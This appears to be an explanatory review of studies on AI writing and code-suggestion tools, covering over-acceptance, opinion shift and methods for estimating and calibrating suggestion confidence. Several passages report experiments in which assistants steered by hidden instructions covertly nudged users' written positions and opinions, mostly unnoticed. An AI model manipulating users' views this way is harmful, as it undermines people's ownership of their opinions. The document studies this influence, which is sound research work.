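The checker looks so harmful because the letter was full of cases it got wrong. Galletta's team put in five errors that Word flagged, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out") and five correct phrases that it flagged by mistake. Word is presumably right more often on ordinary letters, so the totals are weak evidence about whether people should switch the checker off.

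The team then added 32 graduate students and analysed each type of error separately. The checker helped both groups fix the errors it flagged, but both groups also spoiled correct phrases because Word had underlined them. The stronger writers left about twice as many unflagged errors in the letter with the checker as without it. They were able to find those errors but had apparently stopped looking. Tests of an uncertainty mark therefore have to count the errors that people miss in the unmarked text.

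### Wording the writer would not have chosen

A suggestion can be accurate and still alter what a person writes. Arnold and colleagues linked predictive text to shorter, more predictable writing. In its review of such research, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) adds that people writing with a language model use more standard phrases. This is unsurprising, since the software predicts likely text. The students who named parts of a program with Copilot's help also chose names that were more alike.

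Short, predictable suggestions are often fine in routine messages, such as one confirming a meeting. They do more harm when the text is meant to express the writer's own judgment, as in a review. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises experiments in which people wrote more positive reviews with a positively skewed model and more negative ones with a negatively skewed model. Someone who was lukewarm about a restaurant may therefore publish a warmer opinion than they hold. The paper also cites Padmakumar and He, who found that how similar people's essays became depended on how varied the model's suggestions were.

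*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest test, which used whole paragraphs and current types of model. In it, 1,501 British adults wrote about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or finished text, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases.

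More than 10,000 readers then rated both versions without knowing which was which. The researchers also asked the writers how acceptable they would find each kind of change.

| How the writer came across | Change with AI, on a 100-point scale | Writers' average acceptance of such a change |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
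| More extreme in their politics | +4.5 | 35.0 |

The model made the writing clearer, as writers wanted, but it also sharpened the political stance, which most of them said they did not want. The changes were smaller when the model worked from the writer's full paragraph, but they persisted even when its only instruction was to improve the text.

It is hard to say whether these writers over-accepted. Google avoids wrong pronouns in Gmail by suggesting no gendered ones, but a slightly overconfident paragraph is harder to call an error than a wrong pronoun, particularly when its supposed author likes it. Just over half of those who preferred the AI's version said that it reflected their opinion better than their own words had. They may have been right, since people don't always write what they mean. The readers' ratings show that the two versions gave different impressions, but not which impression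 was accurate.

Röttger and colleagues also tested warnings with 669 new writers. Some saw a pop-up message about typical effects of AI, such as its tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme. They had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing a version. The warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited or which version they preferred. The researchers conclude that ignorance of the risk is unlikely to explain the preference. That seems right for ignorance of the general tendency, but a writer can know that AI often exaggerates and still not see where it has done so in a particular paragraph. Like the word "Verify" in Skitka's cockpit experiment, the pop-up was the same whether or not anything was wrong.

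Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance brought no significant improvement either. The researchers had more success when they trained separate models (reward models) to score the AI's paragraphs and used them to choose among several candidates. This distorted the writer's stance less, but writers then accepted the AI's text less often. Some of what people liked about the AI's paragraphs was evidently linked to the distortion.

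### Suggestions that move opinions

Jakesch and colleagues tested whether inline suggestions could also change what people think. They recruited 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in an editor that imitated a Reddit discussion. A third wrote without suggestions. The others saw grey suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word with the Tab key. In one group, hidden instructions made the model generate arguments that social media is good for society, and in the other, that it is bad. Participants then answered a survey on their views, and 500 other people judged the opinion in each sentence of the posts.

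In their posts, participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Opinions in the survey moved less. Of those who had written with the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The shifts in the two assistant groups were 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small.

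Laziness accounts for part of the effect on the posts. Participants who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant's position more than those who took four to six minutes, but the slower writers still followed it. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

Few participants noticed the slant. Among those whose own view matched it, 10% said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

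The researchers had not recorded anyone's opinion beforehand, and they had tested only one topic. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) addressed both limits in a follow-up with 2,582 people, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, some first read a fixed list of the AI's arguments, and some had no help. On a five-point scale, those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect.

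About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. The suggestions may not have caused this shift, because people who ignore suggestions may have differed from the control group to begin with.

The second experiment is stronger on this point. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, fracking or genetically modified organisms. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, one participant began with "In my view," and the software continued with an argument that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Opinions again moved towards the position in the AI's suggestions, whether liberal or conservative, while the control group's did not change.

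This time the team told some participants before the writing task that the AI was biased, and told others afterwards. The researchers expected the warning to work because similar ones had helped people resist misinformation. Neither message reduced the shift in opinions. The experiments measured opinions soon after the task, so they don't show whether the change lasts.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason for the failure in *Reactive Writers*. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then played back each session and asked what the person had been thinking. Most said that when a suggestion appeared, they dropped the thought they were still forming to read it. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. These participants kept the suggestion if they agreed with it or at least saw nothing to object to.

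Participants felt in control because they could reject or rewrite anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but the assistant kept suggesting points about fake news, harassment and mental health. This person accepted the suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Rejected suggestions also affected what people wrote, since some spent their next sentences arguing against them.

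The interviews also showed ordinary over-acceptance. One participant read the suggestions in full for the first few sentences, came to trust them, and then began pressing Tab without reading to the end.

Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the logs of 1,291 writing sessions from Jakesch's experiment. Topics that the assistant favoured took up more of people's essays. One group wrote more about addiction and bullying, and the other wrote more about global connections. Participants were randomly assigned to an assistant, so the difference between the groups must come from the assistants and not simply from the software continuing what writers had begun. Because the analysis covers the same people as Jakesch's experiment, it adds no new evidence that the effect recurs.

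### Whether a changed opinion is an error

One objection is that none of this is a mistake. People change their minds when they come across a good argument, and a writer may be glad to be reminded that harassment on social media is a real problem. The participant who dropped the positive essay had read the suggestions and agreed with them, and we would not call that an error if a friend had made the same points.

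Opinion shift should be measured separately from over-acceptance and d′, which both require someone to sort suggestions into right and wrong. For a question like whether social media is good for society, that person would have to decide which opinion is true. Researchers can still measure opinion shift as Jakesch and Williams-Ceci did, by giving people suggestions that lean in a known direction and seeing how far their opinions move.

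The objection is weaker as a defence of the tools. In Jakesch's experiment, people's views of social media depended partly on which assistant they happened to get, which had no bearing on the merits of social media. A newspaper column can also shift opinions, but its readers usually know that the columnist is arguing for something, whereas most people with a slanted assistant thought it was balanced. The comparison with the fixed list also suggests that the arguments alone do not account for the whole shift, although people may have skimmed the list and paid more attention to sentences that interrupted them. The remaining complaint is about how people came to their opinions, and it holds even if those opinions are reasonable.

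An uncertainty mark would do little about this. The sentence "social media can make teenagers lonely" may be true, well supported and highly probable under the model, so it would go unmarked. A mark based on edit probability, the estimated chance that the user will change the text, would help even less, because writers are least likely to change ideas they readily agree with, and those ideas steered the essays. The slant also lies in the whole run of suggestions, including the arguments that never appear, so there may be no single doubtful phrase to highlight. Even if a mark persuaded people to reject more suggestions, it would not undo the effect of having read them.

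Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning beside each biased suggestion would work better than one before or after the task. Such a warning would have to flag bias rather than uncertainty, and the software would need a way to detect the direction of its own bias. Naaman takes the simpler precaution of writing down his thoughts before turning to AI, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine", as he told Science News.

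## Estimating how likely a suggestion is to be wrong

Factual and coding errors are easier to warn about than slanted arguments because someone can check them. To mark an error or hold it back, software first needs to estimate the probability that each suggestion, line or word is wrong. The developer has to decide which event should count as "wrong" when estimating that probability.

### Four things the number could predict

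A suggestion's confidence score could be the chance that the model would write a given token, that the code will pass its tests, that the user will accept the suggestion, or that the user will have to edit it.

Suppose a model suggests code that creates a list of unpaid invoices. It might give the names `unpaid`, `overdue` and `open_invoices` a probability of about 20% each. The code would work with any of these names, even though each has a low generation probability.

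*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) gives an example of a function GPT-4o wrote that should rotate the digits of a number to the right, or reverse them if the shift is greater than the number of digits. GPT-4o used `>=` where it needed `>`, so rotating 12 by two places gives 21 instead of 12. The rest of the code is fine, and nothing about the faulty line looks odd.

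| The number predicts that | New variable name | `>=` in place of `>` |
|---|---|---|
| the model would write this token | Low, since several names fit | Can be high, since `>=` is common in such checks |
| the code will pass its tests | High | Low, if a test covers the boundary |
| the user will accept the suggestion | Fairly high | Also fairly high, if the error is hard to see |
| the user will have to edit it | Moderate, since the user may want another name | High |

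A model's generation probabilities can be well calibrated for single tokens and still be a poor guide to whether the code works. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) found that Codex's probabilities for single tokens agreed well with how often those tokens matched the real code. But among thousands of completed lines, those with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests only 52% of the time.

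How likely a suggestion is to be correct depends on how "correct" is defined. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored the same repairs in three ways. When Llama 3.1 70B tried to repair security flaws, its code matched the reference fix exactly 9.7% of the time, moved closer to that fix 31.2% of the time, and satisfied an automated security checker 72.9% of the time. An accurate confidence score for these repairs would average about 10%, 31% or 73% under the three definitions, respectively.

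Edit probability is the best basis for an uncertainty mark because it shows where to check. It also worked better than generation probability for highlighting in user experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. But if nobody notices a wrong `>=`, it stays unedited and is counted as correct in the edit log.

### Calibration and skill

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often suggestions are right, so that 80% of the suggestions given 80% confidence are right. A team with calibrated scores could review high-confidence code quickly and low-confidence code carefully, and would know roughly what risk it was taking.

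The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort suggestions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its suggestions that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert r_m - c_m \rvert$$

Here $N$ is the number of suggestions, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, $r_m$ is the share of those that were right, and $c_m$ is their average confidence. A lower ECE is better, but confidence scores that don't separate right suggestions from wrong ones can also have a low ECE. If 40% of all suggestions are right, a tool that gives every suggestion 40% confidence has an ECE of zero.

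The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is harder to fool. It is the average squared gap between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right suggestion and 0 for a wrong one:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier skill score compares this with the score from always predicting the average. If $\bar{y}$ is the share of suggestions that are right, that simple forecast has a Brier score of $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, so:

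$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and predicting the average for every suggestion has a skill of 0. A forecast with a skill below 0 is worse than predicting the average.

Suppose a tool gives 90% confidence to five suggestions, three of them right, and 60% to five others, one of them right. The two bins are off by 0.3 and 0.4, so the ECE is 0.35. The Brier score is:

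$$\frac{3(0.1)^2 + 2(0.9)^2 + 1(0.4)^2 + 4(0.6)^2}{10} = 0.325$$

Four of the ten suggestions are right, so always predicting 40% would score 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The tool's skill is 1 − 0.325/0.24, or −0.35.

This tool is overconfident, but its scores do contain information, since the suggestions it rates higher are right more often. Platt scaling can correct the overconfidence. It takes suggestions with known outcomes and fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that convert the raw confidence into a new one:

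$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a s + b)}}, \qquad s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

(Some researchers use the logarithm of the confidence, or the confidence itself, for $s$.) In the example, the best fit is $a = 1$ and $b = -1.79$, which turns 90% into 60% and 60% into 20%.

| | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence (90% and 60%) | 0.35 | 0.325 | −0.35 |
| After Platt scaling (60% and 20%) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
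| Always 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

Forecasts of uncertain events rarely score close to 1, so a skill of 0.17 is better than it may look. Spiess and colleagues point out that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the website FiveThirtyEight scored about 0.13 when predicting World Cup matches.

Platt scaling normally leaves the suggestions in the same order, so it does not improve discrimination. The AUC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right suggestion scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the example gives 0.71 both before and after scaling. If a score contains hardly any information, Platt scaling moves all its values close to the average, which Spiess and colleagues call "bucket collapse". This brings the ECE close to zero, so anyone who does not also check the skill could mistake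 the result for success.

Spiess and colleagues found that scaling could need more than 64 labelled examples to help, and that results kept improving into the hundreds. The fitted numbers also depend on the task. Scaling fitted on one set of function-writing problems worked almost as well on another, with average skill falling only from 0.14 to 0.12. But when scaling fitted on line completion was applied to function writing, skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28. A developer who changes the model or adds a new kind of suggestion would be wise to collect fresh labels.

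One refinement is to correct the scores separately for different kinds of code. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, grouped problems by programming language, length and complexity. On a set of problems in 40 languages, their best method roughly doubled the skill of the scores for Qwen3 Coder, an open model, from 0.16 with Platt scaling to 0.32. Grouping by language helped most, because models are better at some languages than others. The gain was larger for OpenAI's GPT-OSS on competition problems, from 0.19 to 0.76, but nearly all of that model's failures were answers with no usable code, so the length groups may mostly have identified empty answers, which a user would spot anyway.

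### What token probabilities reveal

Using token probabilities takes the least extra computation, because the software has already calculated them while writing the suggestion and only has to combine them into one number. An average is the obvious choice, but it can stay high even when an important token has a low probability. If 50 tokens have a probability of 99% and one has 30%, the average is still about 98%.

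Lin and colleagues tested the lowest token probability in a suggestion as a confidence score, instead of the average. They had 14 models fix bugs, repair security flaws and respond to code reviews. For bug fixes, the average was nearly useless after Platt scaling because almost all suggestions fell into one to three of the ten confidence bins. The lowest probability spread the scores across five to nine bins and better distinguished correct fixes from incorrect ones.

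The lowest probability ranked responses to code reviews less well, and averages did slightly better there. A reviewer's comment usually allows several good answers, so a low probability may only mean that several answers were good, as with the name for the invoices.

No way of combining token probabilities fully solves the problem. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested 17 signals available during or after writing and six available beforehand, using four small code models. Most of the signals came from token probabilities, and the rest from comparing samples or asking a model to judge the code. The best of the 17 had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.70, depending on the model and the problems, and no signal was consistently best. In one example, two programs had to check whether any two numbers in a list were close together. The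 program that compared every pair passed and the one that compared only neighbours failed, but their average token probabilities were similar.

Calibrating these signals brought confidence closer to the average pass rate but added little skill. Campos and colleagues got better results with newer models that write out their reasoning before the code. For Qwen3 Coder, averaging confidence over both the reasoning and the code gave more skill than averaging over the code alone. There is seldom time to generate reasoning before an inline suggestion. Gmail, for example, allowed its system 60 milliseconds.

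### Agreement among samples

Software can also have the model generate several versions of a suggestion and check what they have in common. Gros and Devanbu generated one main version and five others with more variation. If a token from the main version also appeared in three of the other five, they gave it a confidence of 3/5.

Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023), in *R-U-SURE?*, treat each sample as something the user might have intended to write. Their method takes one sample as the suggestion and labels each token SURE or UNSURE. It looks for the labels that would be most useful on average across the samples:

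$$\tilde{s} = \arg\max_{s}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u(g^{(k)}, s)$$

Here $g^{(k)}$ is one of the $K$ samples, $s$ is the suggestion with its labels, and $u$ is how useful $s$ would be to someone who wanted to write $g^{(k)}$. In a simple version, a SURE token gains 1 point if the user can keep it and loses 1 if the user has to delete it. An UNSURE token gains less if kept (0.7 in one example) because the user spends time checking it, and loses less if deleted (0.3) because a user who is already checking can fix a mistake more easily.

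Suppose a share $q$ of the samples agree on a token. Labelling it SURE earns $q - (1-q)$ points on average, and labelling it UNSURE earns $0.7q - 0.3(1-q)$. SURE is the better label when more than 70% of the samples agree. Below 30%, both labels lose points on average, and the software should leave the token out. The full method is more complicated because it chooses all the labels together and aligns samples of different lengths. On three coding tasks, it gave a better balance of correct and incorrect predictions than rules based on token probabilities.

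R-U-SURE would probably mark the name of the invoice list as UNSURE, because the samples would contain different names. That is reasonable for predicting edits, even though any of the names would work. Johnson and colleagues assume that the model's samples reflect what users are likely to want, so the method would miss the wrong `>=` if the model made the same mistake in every sample.

### Asking the model

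Another approach is to show the model its own suggestion and ask how likely it is to be correct. The software can request a percentage, or ask a true-or-false question and use the probability the model gives to "True". Spiess and colleagues tried both with GPT-3.5 on line completion, and neither did better than always predicting the average rate of correct suggestions, even after Platt scaling.

The skill score rose to 0.15 after scaling when the prompt included five earlier completions that resembled the current code, each labeled correct or incorrect. Five randomly chosen completions did not help. To use this method, a developer needs a store of past completions with known outcomes.

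Asking a model how confident it is also takes time. GPT-4o's answers in Gros and Devanbu's tests averaged 432 tokens because the model could reason before giving its numbers. Gros and Devanbu suggest that an editor could show the suggestion first and the confidence a moment later, but by then the user may have pressed Tab. Training can make stated confidence more accurate, but it does not remove the delay when the model has to write a long answer.

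### Probes

A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called internal activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a line of code is correct.

Activations seem to contain information that output probabilities lack. Rathnasuriya and Yang found systematic differences between the activations for passing and failing programs that did not show up in token confidence, though they describe this part of their work as exploratory. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) cites a study by Bui and colleagues in which activations correlated strongly with whether a program passed its tests. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) uses activations to rank candidate programs and pick the most promising one without running tests.

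Gros and Devanbu's probe takes the activations from a middle layer of the model and compresses them to 32 numbers per token. To score a line, it keeps the largest value of each number across the line's tokens, and a final formula converts these 32 values into the chance that the line is right. The same probe can also score a single token or a whole function.

A probe on the model that wrote the code adds little delay, but outside researchers cannot see the activations of a closed model such as GPT-4o. Gros and Devanbu instead fed GPT-4o's finished code to small open models and probed those, so their probe for GPT-4o works as an automated reviewer of that code.

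### A test on lines that needed repair

To train and evaluate such estimates, researchers need to know which lines were wrong, but a failed test does not identify them. Gros and Devanbu identified them using minimal patches, the smallest changes that made a failing program pass.

Gros and Devanbu started with 1,775 programming problems, of which GPT-4o solved 46%. They gave the failed programs to two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, along with details of the failed tests and a correct solution if one existed. The stronger models had to fix each program while changing as little as possible. Of the fixes that passed every test, the researchers kept the smallest. If neither model succeeded, the researchers compared the program with the known solution.

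A token counted as wrong if the patch changed it, removed it, or inserted something just before it, so the labels cover missing code as well as faulty code. A line counted as right only if the patch kept all its tokens.

The table gives each method's skill at predicting which lines of GPT-4o's code the patch would leave unchanged. The last column covers only problems from real GitHub projects. For that column, Gros and Devanbu trained the probes on the other problems but used some labels from the GitHub projects for Platt scaling.

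| Source of the estimate | Skill before scaling | Skill after scaling | After scaling, GitHub projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Agreement among samples | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Asking GPT-4o | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Probe on a small model (0.5 billion parameters) | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Probe on a larger model (7 billion parameters) | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

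Across all the problems, the probes reached a skill score of about 0.2, well above the weather service's threshold. They needed little scaling, and even the smaller one worked on code from a far more capable model.

The probes did much worse in the last column, which is closer to ordinary programming. Gros and Devanbu conclude that a probe needs training data similar to the code it will be used on. The combined results may also overstate how well the probes locate errors. GPT-4o solved 85% of the problems in one set and 24% in another, so a probe could gain skill by recognising the type of problem without finding the faulty line.

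Agreement among samples performed best on the GitHub projects, with a skill of 0.19. Because it needs labels only for scaling, it is the most practical choice for a developer with few labelled examples.

The labels also leave out some of the hardest errors. Gros and Devanbu found patches for only 61% of the failures across GPT-4o and a smaller model, and they discarded the rest, nearly all of which were competition problems. GPT-4o is also well behind the models of late 2026, whose errors may be harder to find.

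The method could be somewhat useful for prose, which has no tests to supply labels. Gros and Devanbu applied a probe trained only on code to 1,200 written answers, some of which contained invented facts. The probe had an AUC of 0.72 and, after rescaling, a skill score of 0.07.

### The JetBrains test on 24.8 million suggestions

*Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration on a much larger scale, using records from JetBrains' code editors. The records covered 24,767,961 suggestions in Java, Python and Kotlin that users saw on about 760,000 devices between January and July 2025. All the suggestions came from Mellum, JetBrains' own 4-billion-parameter completion model, and users accepted 26% of them.

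The raw confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The researchers first fitted Platt scaling on 20,039 exercises in which the model had to restore missing code, scoring each attempt by its similarity to the original code. They then checked how well the scaled confidence predicted acceptance in the records. In a second test, they gave each user a separate calibrator that kept learning from that person's decisions.

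| | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.301 | 0.300 | −0.558 |
| One calibrator for everyone | 0.092 | 0.195 | −0.015 |
| One for each person | 0.066 | 0.166 | 0.020 |
| One for each person and project | 0.068 | 0.165 | 0.013 |

The general calibrator removed more than two-thirds of the calibration error, but its forecasts were still slightly worse than predicting 26% every time. Separate calibrators for each language brought no consistent improvement.

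Personal calibration looks much better by Brier score than by skill because the skill score compares it with a running estimate of the acceptance rate. That estimate adapts as decisions come in and is already a better guess than assuming 26% for everyone. Knowing the model's confidence in a particular suggestion improved on it by only 2%. The gain was 0.024 for the most active users and 0.009 for the least active. It varied widely between users, with a standard deviation of 0.107, so it was probably negative for many of them. Calibrating by project was worse when there was little data, with a skill of −0.040 for the least active combinations of user and project.

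The general calibrator was at a disadvantage because it learned from restored code but was tested on acceptance. This mismatch cannot fully explain its poor results, because the personal calibrators learned from acceptances and still had little skill. Koohestani and colleagues conclude that average token probability does not reflect what developers value. Acceptance also depends on factors unrelated to the suggestion, such as whether the programmer had paused for help or was already typing something else.

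In the study, model confidence hardly predicted which completions users would accept, even though many tools use it to choose which ones to show. The study covers only one small model and one kind of confidence score, so a probe or a set of samples might do better.

### Why acceptance copies users' mistakes

A score that predicted acceptance perfectly would still be a bad warning of errors. Suppose users accept 20 of 100 correct suggestions written in an unfamiliar style, and 60 of 100 conventional-looking suggestions that each contain a reversed comparison. A perfectly calibrated acceptance score would give 20% to the first group and 60% to the second. It would have an ECE of zero and a skill of 0.17, the same as the rescaled tool in the earlier example, but it would rank every wrong suggestion above every right one.

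An editor that displayed that score as confidence would encourage people to accept the errors they already miss. Those acceptances would then be recorded as further evidence that the suggestions were good. For example, most of Sandoval's students accepted the same memory bug at least once, and each acceptance would have counted as evidence that the code was correct.

Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, since a developer may also reject a correct suggestion after thinking of a better one. Acceptance records are still good for predicting whether a developer will want a suggestion, but estimating whether it is wrong requires at least a sample of suggestions with labels from tests, minimal patches or expert reviewers. Spiess and colleagues propose that companies collect examples for their prompting method from either test runs or acceptances,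 but only test runs would avoid teaching the model to treat errors that users miss as correct code.

### What developers want to see

Koohestani and colleagues also asked how an editor should display reliability. They held design sessions with three professional designers, interviewed five developers and then surveyed 153 more. The designers wanted a minimal display that helped users decide what to do next. The developers they interviewed preferred explanations to numbers, and all five wanted to set the threshold for a warning themselves.

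The survey compared two mock-ups. In one, a yellow signal appeared beside an inline completion, and hovering over the signal showed a message prompting the user to review the completion. In the other, the user requested code in a panel inside the editor, and yellow highlighting marked the lines of medium reliability. Both mock-ups had a median rating of 3 out of 5 for usefulness and 2 out of 5 for disruption. When asked to choose, 76 developers preferred the highlighted lines, 55 preferred the signal on inline completions, and 17 wanted neither.

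Koohestani and colleagues conclude that developers prefer colours to numbers. Their survey only weakly supports this, because both mock-ups used colour and neither showed a number. The evidence for it comes from the design sessions and the five interviews. The survey also used still images, so developers had to imagine how the signals would affect their work, and none had to decide whether to accept a suggestion.

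## Withholding weak suggestions, and training models on acceptance

A tool that can estimate how likely a suggestion is to be wrong can withhold it when the risk is too high, instead of showing it with a visual signal of uncertainty. Users can't accept a wrong suggestion that never appears, and they don't spend time reading it. But the tool will also withhold some correct suggestions, and when nothing appears, users can't tell whether the tool was unsure, was slow or had nothing to offer.

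### When a suggestion is worth showing

A suggestion is worth showing if the expected benefit of a right one exceeds the cost of reading it plus the expected loss from accepting a wrong one:

$$pHb > k + (1-p)FL$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the suggestion is right, $b$ is the time a right one saves, $k$ is the time it takes to read, and $L$ is the time lost if the user accepts a wrong one. As before, $H$ and $F$ are the shares of right and wrong suggestions that users accept. Solving for $p$ gives the display threshold:

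$$p > \frac{k + FL}{Hb + FL}$$

Suppose users accept 60% of right suggestions and 30% of wrong ones, as in the earlier example without a mark. Reading a suggestion takes 2 seconds, accepting a right one saves 10, and an accepted error takes a minute to find and fix. The threshold for showing a suggestion is then (2 + 18)/(6 + 18), or an 83% chance of being right. Only 80% of the suggestions in that example were right, so a tool that couldn't distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones would waste an average of 0.8 seconds of the user's time per suggestion shown.

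| Situation | Loss from an accepted error | Over-acceptance rate | Show if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine email | 5 seconds | 30% | 47% |
| Ordinary code | 1 minute | 30% | 83% |
| Ordinary code with Mark Y | 1 minute | 15% | 73% |
| Code that handles passwords | 10 minutes | 30% | 98% |

Mark Y, which halved over-acceptance in the earlier example, lowers the threshold because users catch more of the errors they see, so a tool with a good uncertainty mark can show more suggestions. The formula treats $H$ and $F$ as fixed, but users who see only strong suggestions may check them less, as Skitka's students did with a usually reliable aid.

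Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived a similar threshold for the chance that the user will accept:

$$P^* = \frac{\text{reading time} + \text{waiting time}}{\text{writing time after rejecting} - \text{editing time after accepting}}$$

If a programmer waits half a second for a suggestion, reads it in 2 seconds and edits it in 5, and would need 15 seconds to write the code by hand, the tool should stay silent when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. This calculation counts errors only through the time spent editing them, so a suggestion looks more worthwhile when nobody notices its bug.

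The times are also hard to predict. The researchers' best model of reading time explained only 13% of its variation, so they used only the predicted chance of acceptance. Google avoided the problem in Gmail by choosing a threshold that produced a target number of suggestions. Chen and colleagues set the threshold separately for each language, so users saw suggestions about equally often. As a result, if the model is weaker in one language, people writing in that language will see more wrong suggestions.

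The right threshold also depends on the user, since interruptions bother some people more than others. Windsurf, another code editor, found that its customers disagreed about which completion model was better because they wanted different behaviour. It added an "aggression" setting that lets them choose.

### Filters that predict acceptance

Mozannar and colleagues built a filter from two weeks of Copilot records, covering 168,807 suggestions shown to 535 Python programmers at Microsoft. Koohestani and colleagues found that a model's confidence barely predicts acceptance, but this filter also used the code, the suggestion and the programmer's last few actions. It distinguished accepted suggestions from rejected ones with an AUC of 0.78. Without the suggestion as input, its AUC was 0.63, which was still high enough to rule out some suggestions before Copilot generated them.

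At a cautious setting, the filter would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 94.7%. At a less cautious setting, it would have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. Hiding suggestions at random would also have removed mostly rejected ones, because programmers rejected 77.5% of all suggestions in the test data.

The researchers calculate that the bolder setting would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, and say this is probably an overestimate. Their formula undercounts the accepted suggestions that the filter would have hidden. Out of 1,000 suggestions, it would have hidden 529, including 46 (about a fifth) of the 225 that programmers accepted. That leaves 179 accepted out of 471, an acceptance rate of 38%.

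*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) therefore seems optimistic in reasoning that JetBrains could probably withhold two-thirds of its completions without much effect on users, since they accept about 30%. That would take a nearly perfect filter. The reasoning also assumes that rejected suggestions are useless, but the students who could only look at the names Copilot suggested still copied them.

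*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher accuracy. The researchers used about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. They trained a small neural network called CSAP on the earliest 80% and tested it on the rest. CSAP predicted 97.3% of decisions correctly, whereas always predicting rejection would have scored about 90%, since developers accepted about a tenth of the suggestions. CSAP would have hidden only 13.6% of the suggestions that developers accepted.

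However, CSAP does not use the suggested code as an input. Its 12 inputs include how often the developer and the project accepted suggestions over the previous week, the average length of the developer's past suggestions, and the editor version. The editor version mattered most, and accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions. Jiang and colleagues think this is because the model behind the tool had fallen behind newer programming libraries. CSAP can predict when a developer is likely to accept a suggestion, but it gives right and wrong suggestions the same score if they appear in the same circumstances.

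Even a perfect acceptance filter would save reading time but not reduce over-acceptance, because it would hide only the errors that users were going to reject anyway. In the example of 1,000 suggestions, users rejected 140 of the 200 wrong ones and accepted 60. If a filter hid 100 of the 140 rejected ones, users would still accept 60 wrong suggestions, now out of 100 shown, and the over-acceptance rate would double from 30% to 60%.

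### Waiting for a pause

A tool can also briefly delay a suggestion. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, tested this with nine experienced developers at a university over two months. At first, suggestions appeared after every keystroke. The researchers then added a fixed delay of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, depending on the day. Finally, they made the delay adaptive. Once a minute, a language model classified the developer's activity as writing or debugging, which set the range of permitted delays. Within that range, the tool waited less if the developer had recently accepted more suggestions.

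| | No delay | Fixed delay | Adaptive delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 4.9% | 15.4% | 18.6% |
| Suggestions rejected within 0.3 seconds | 8.3% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

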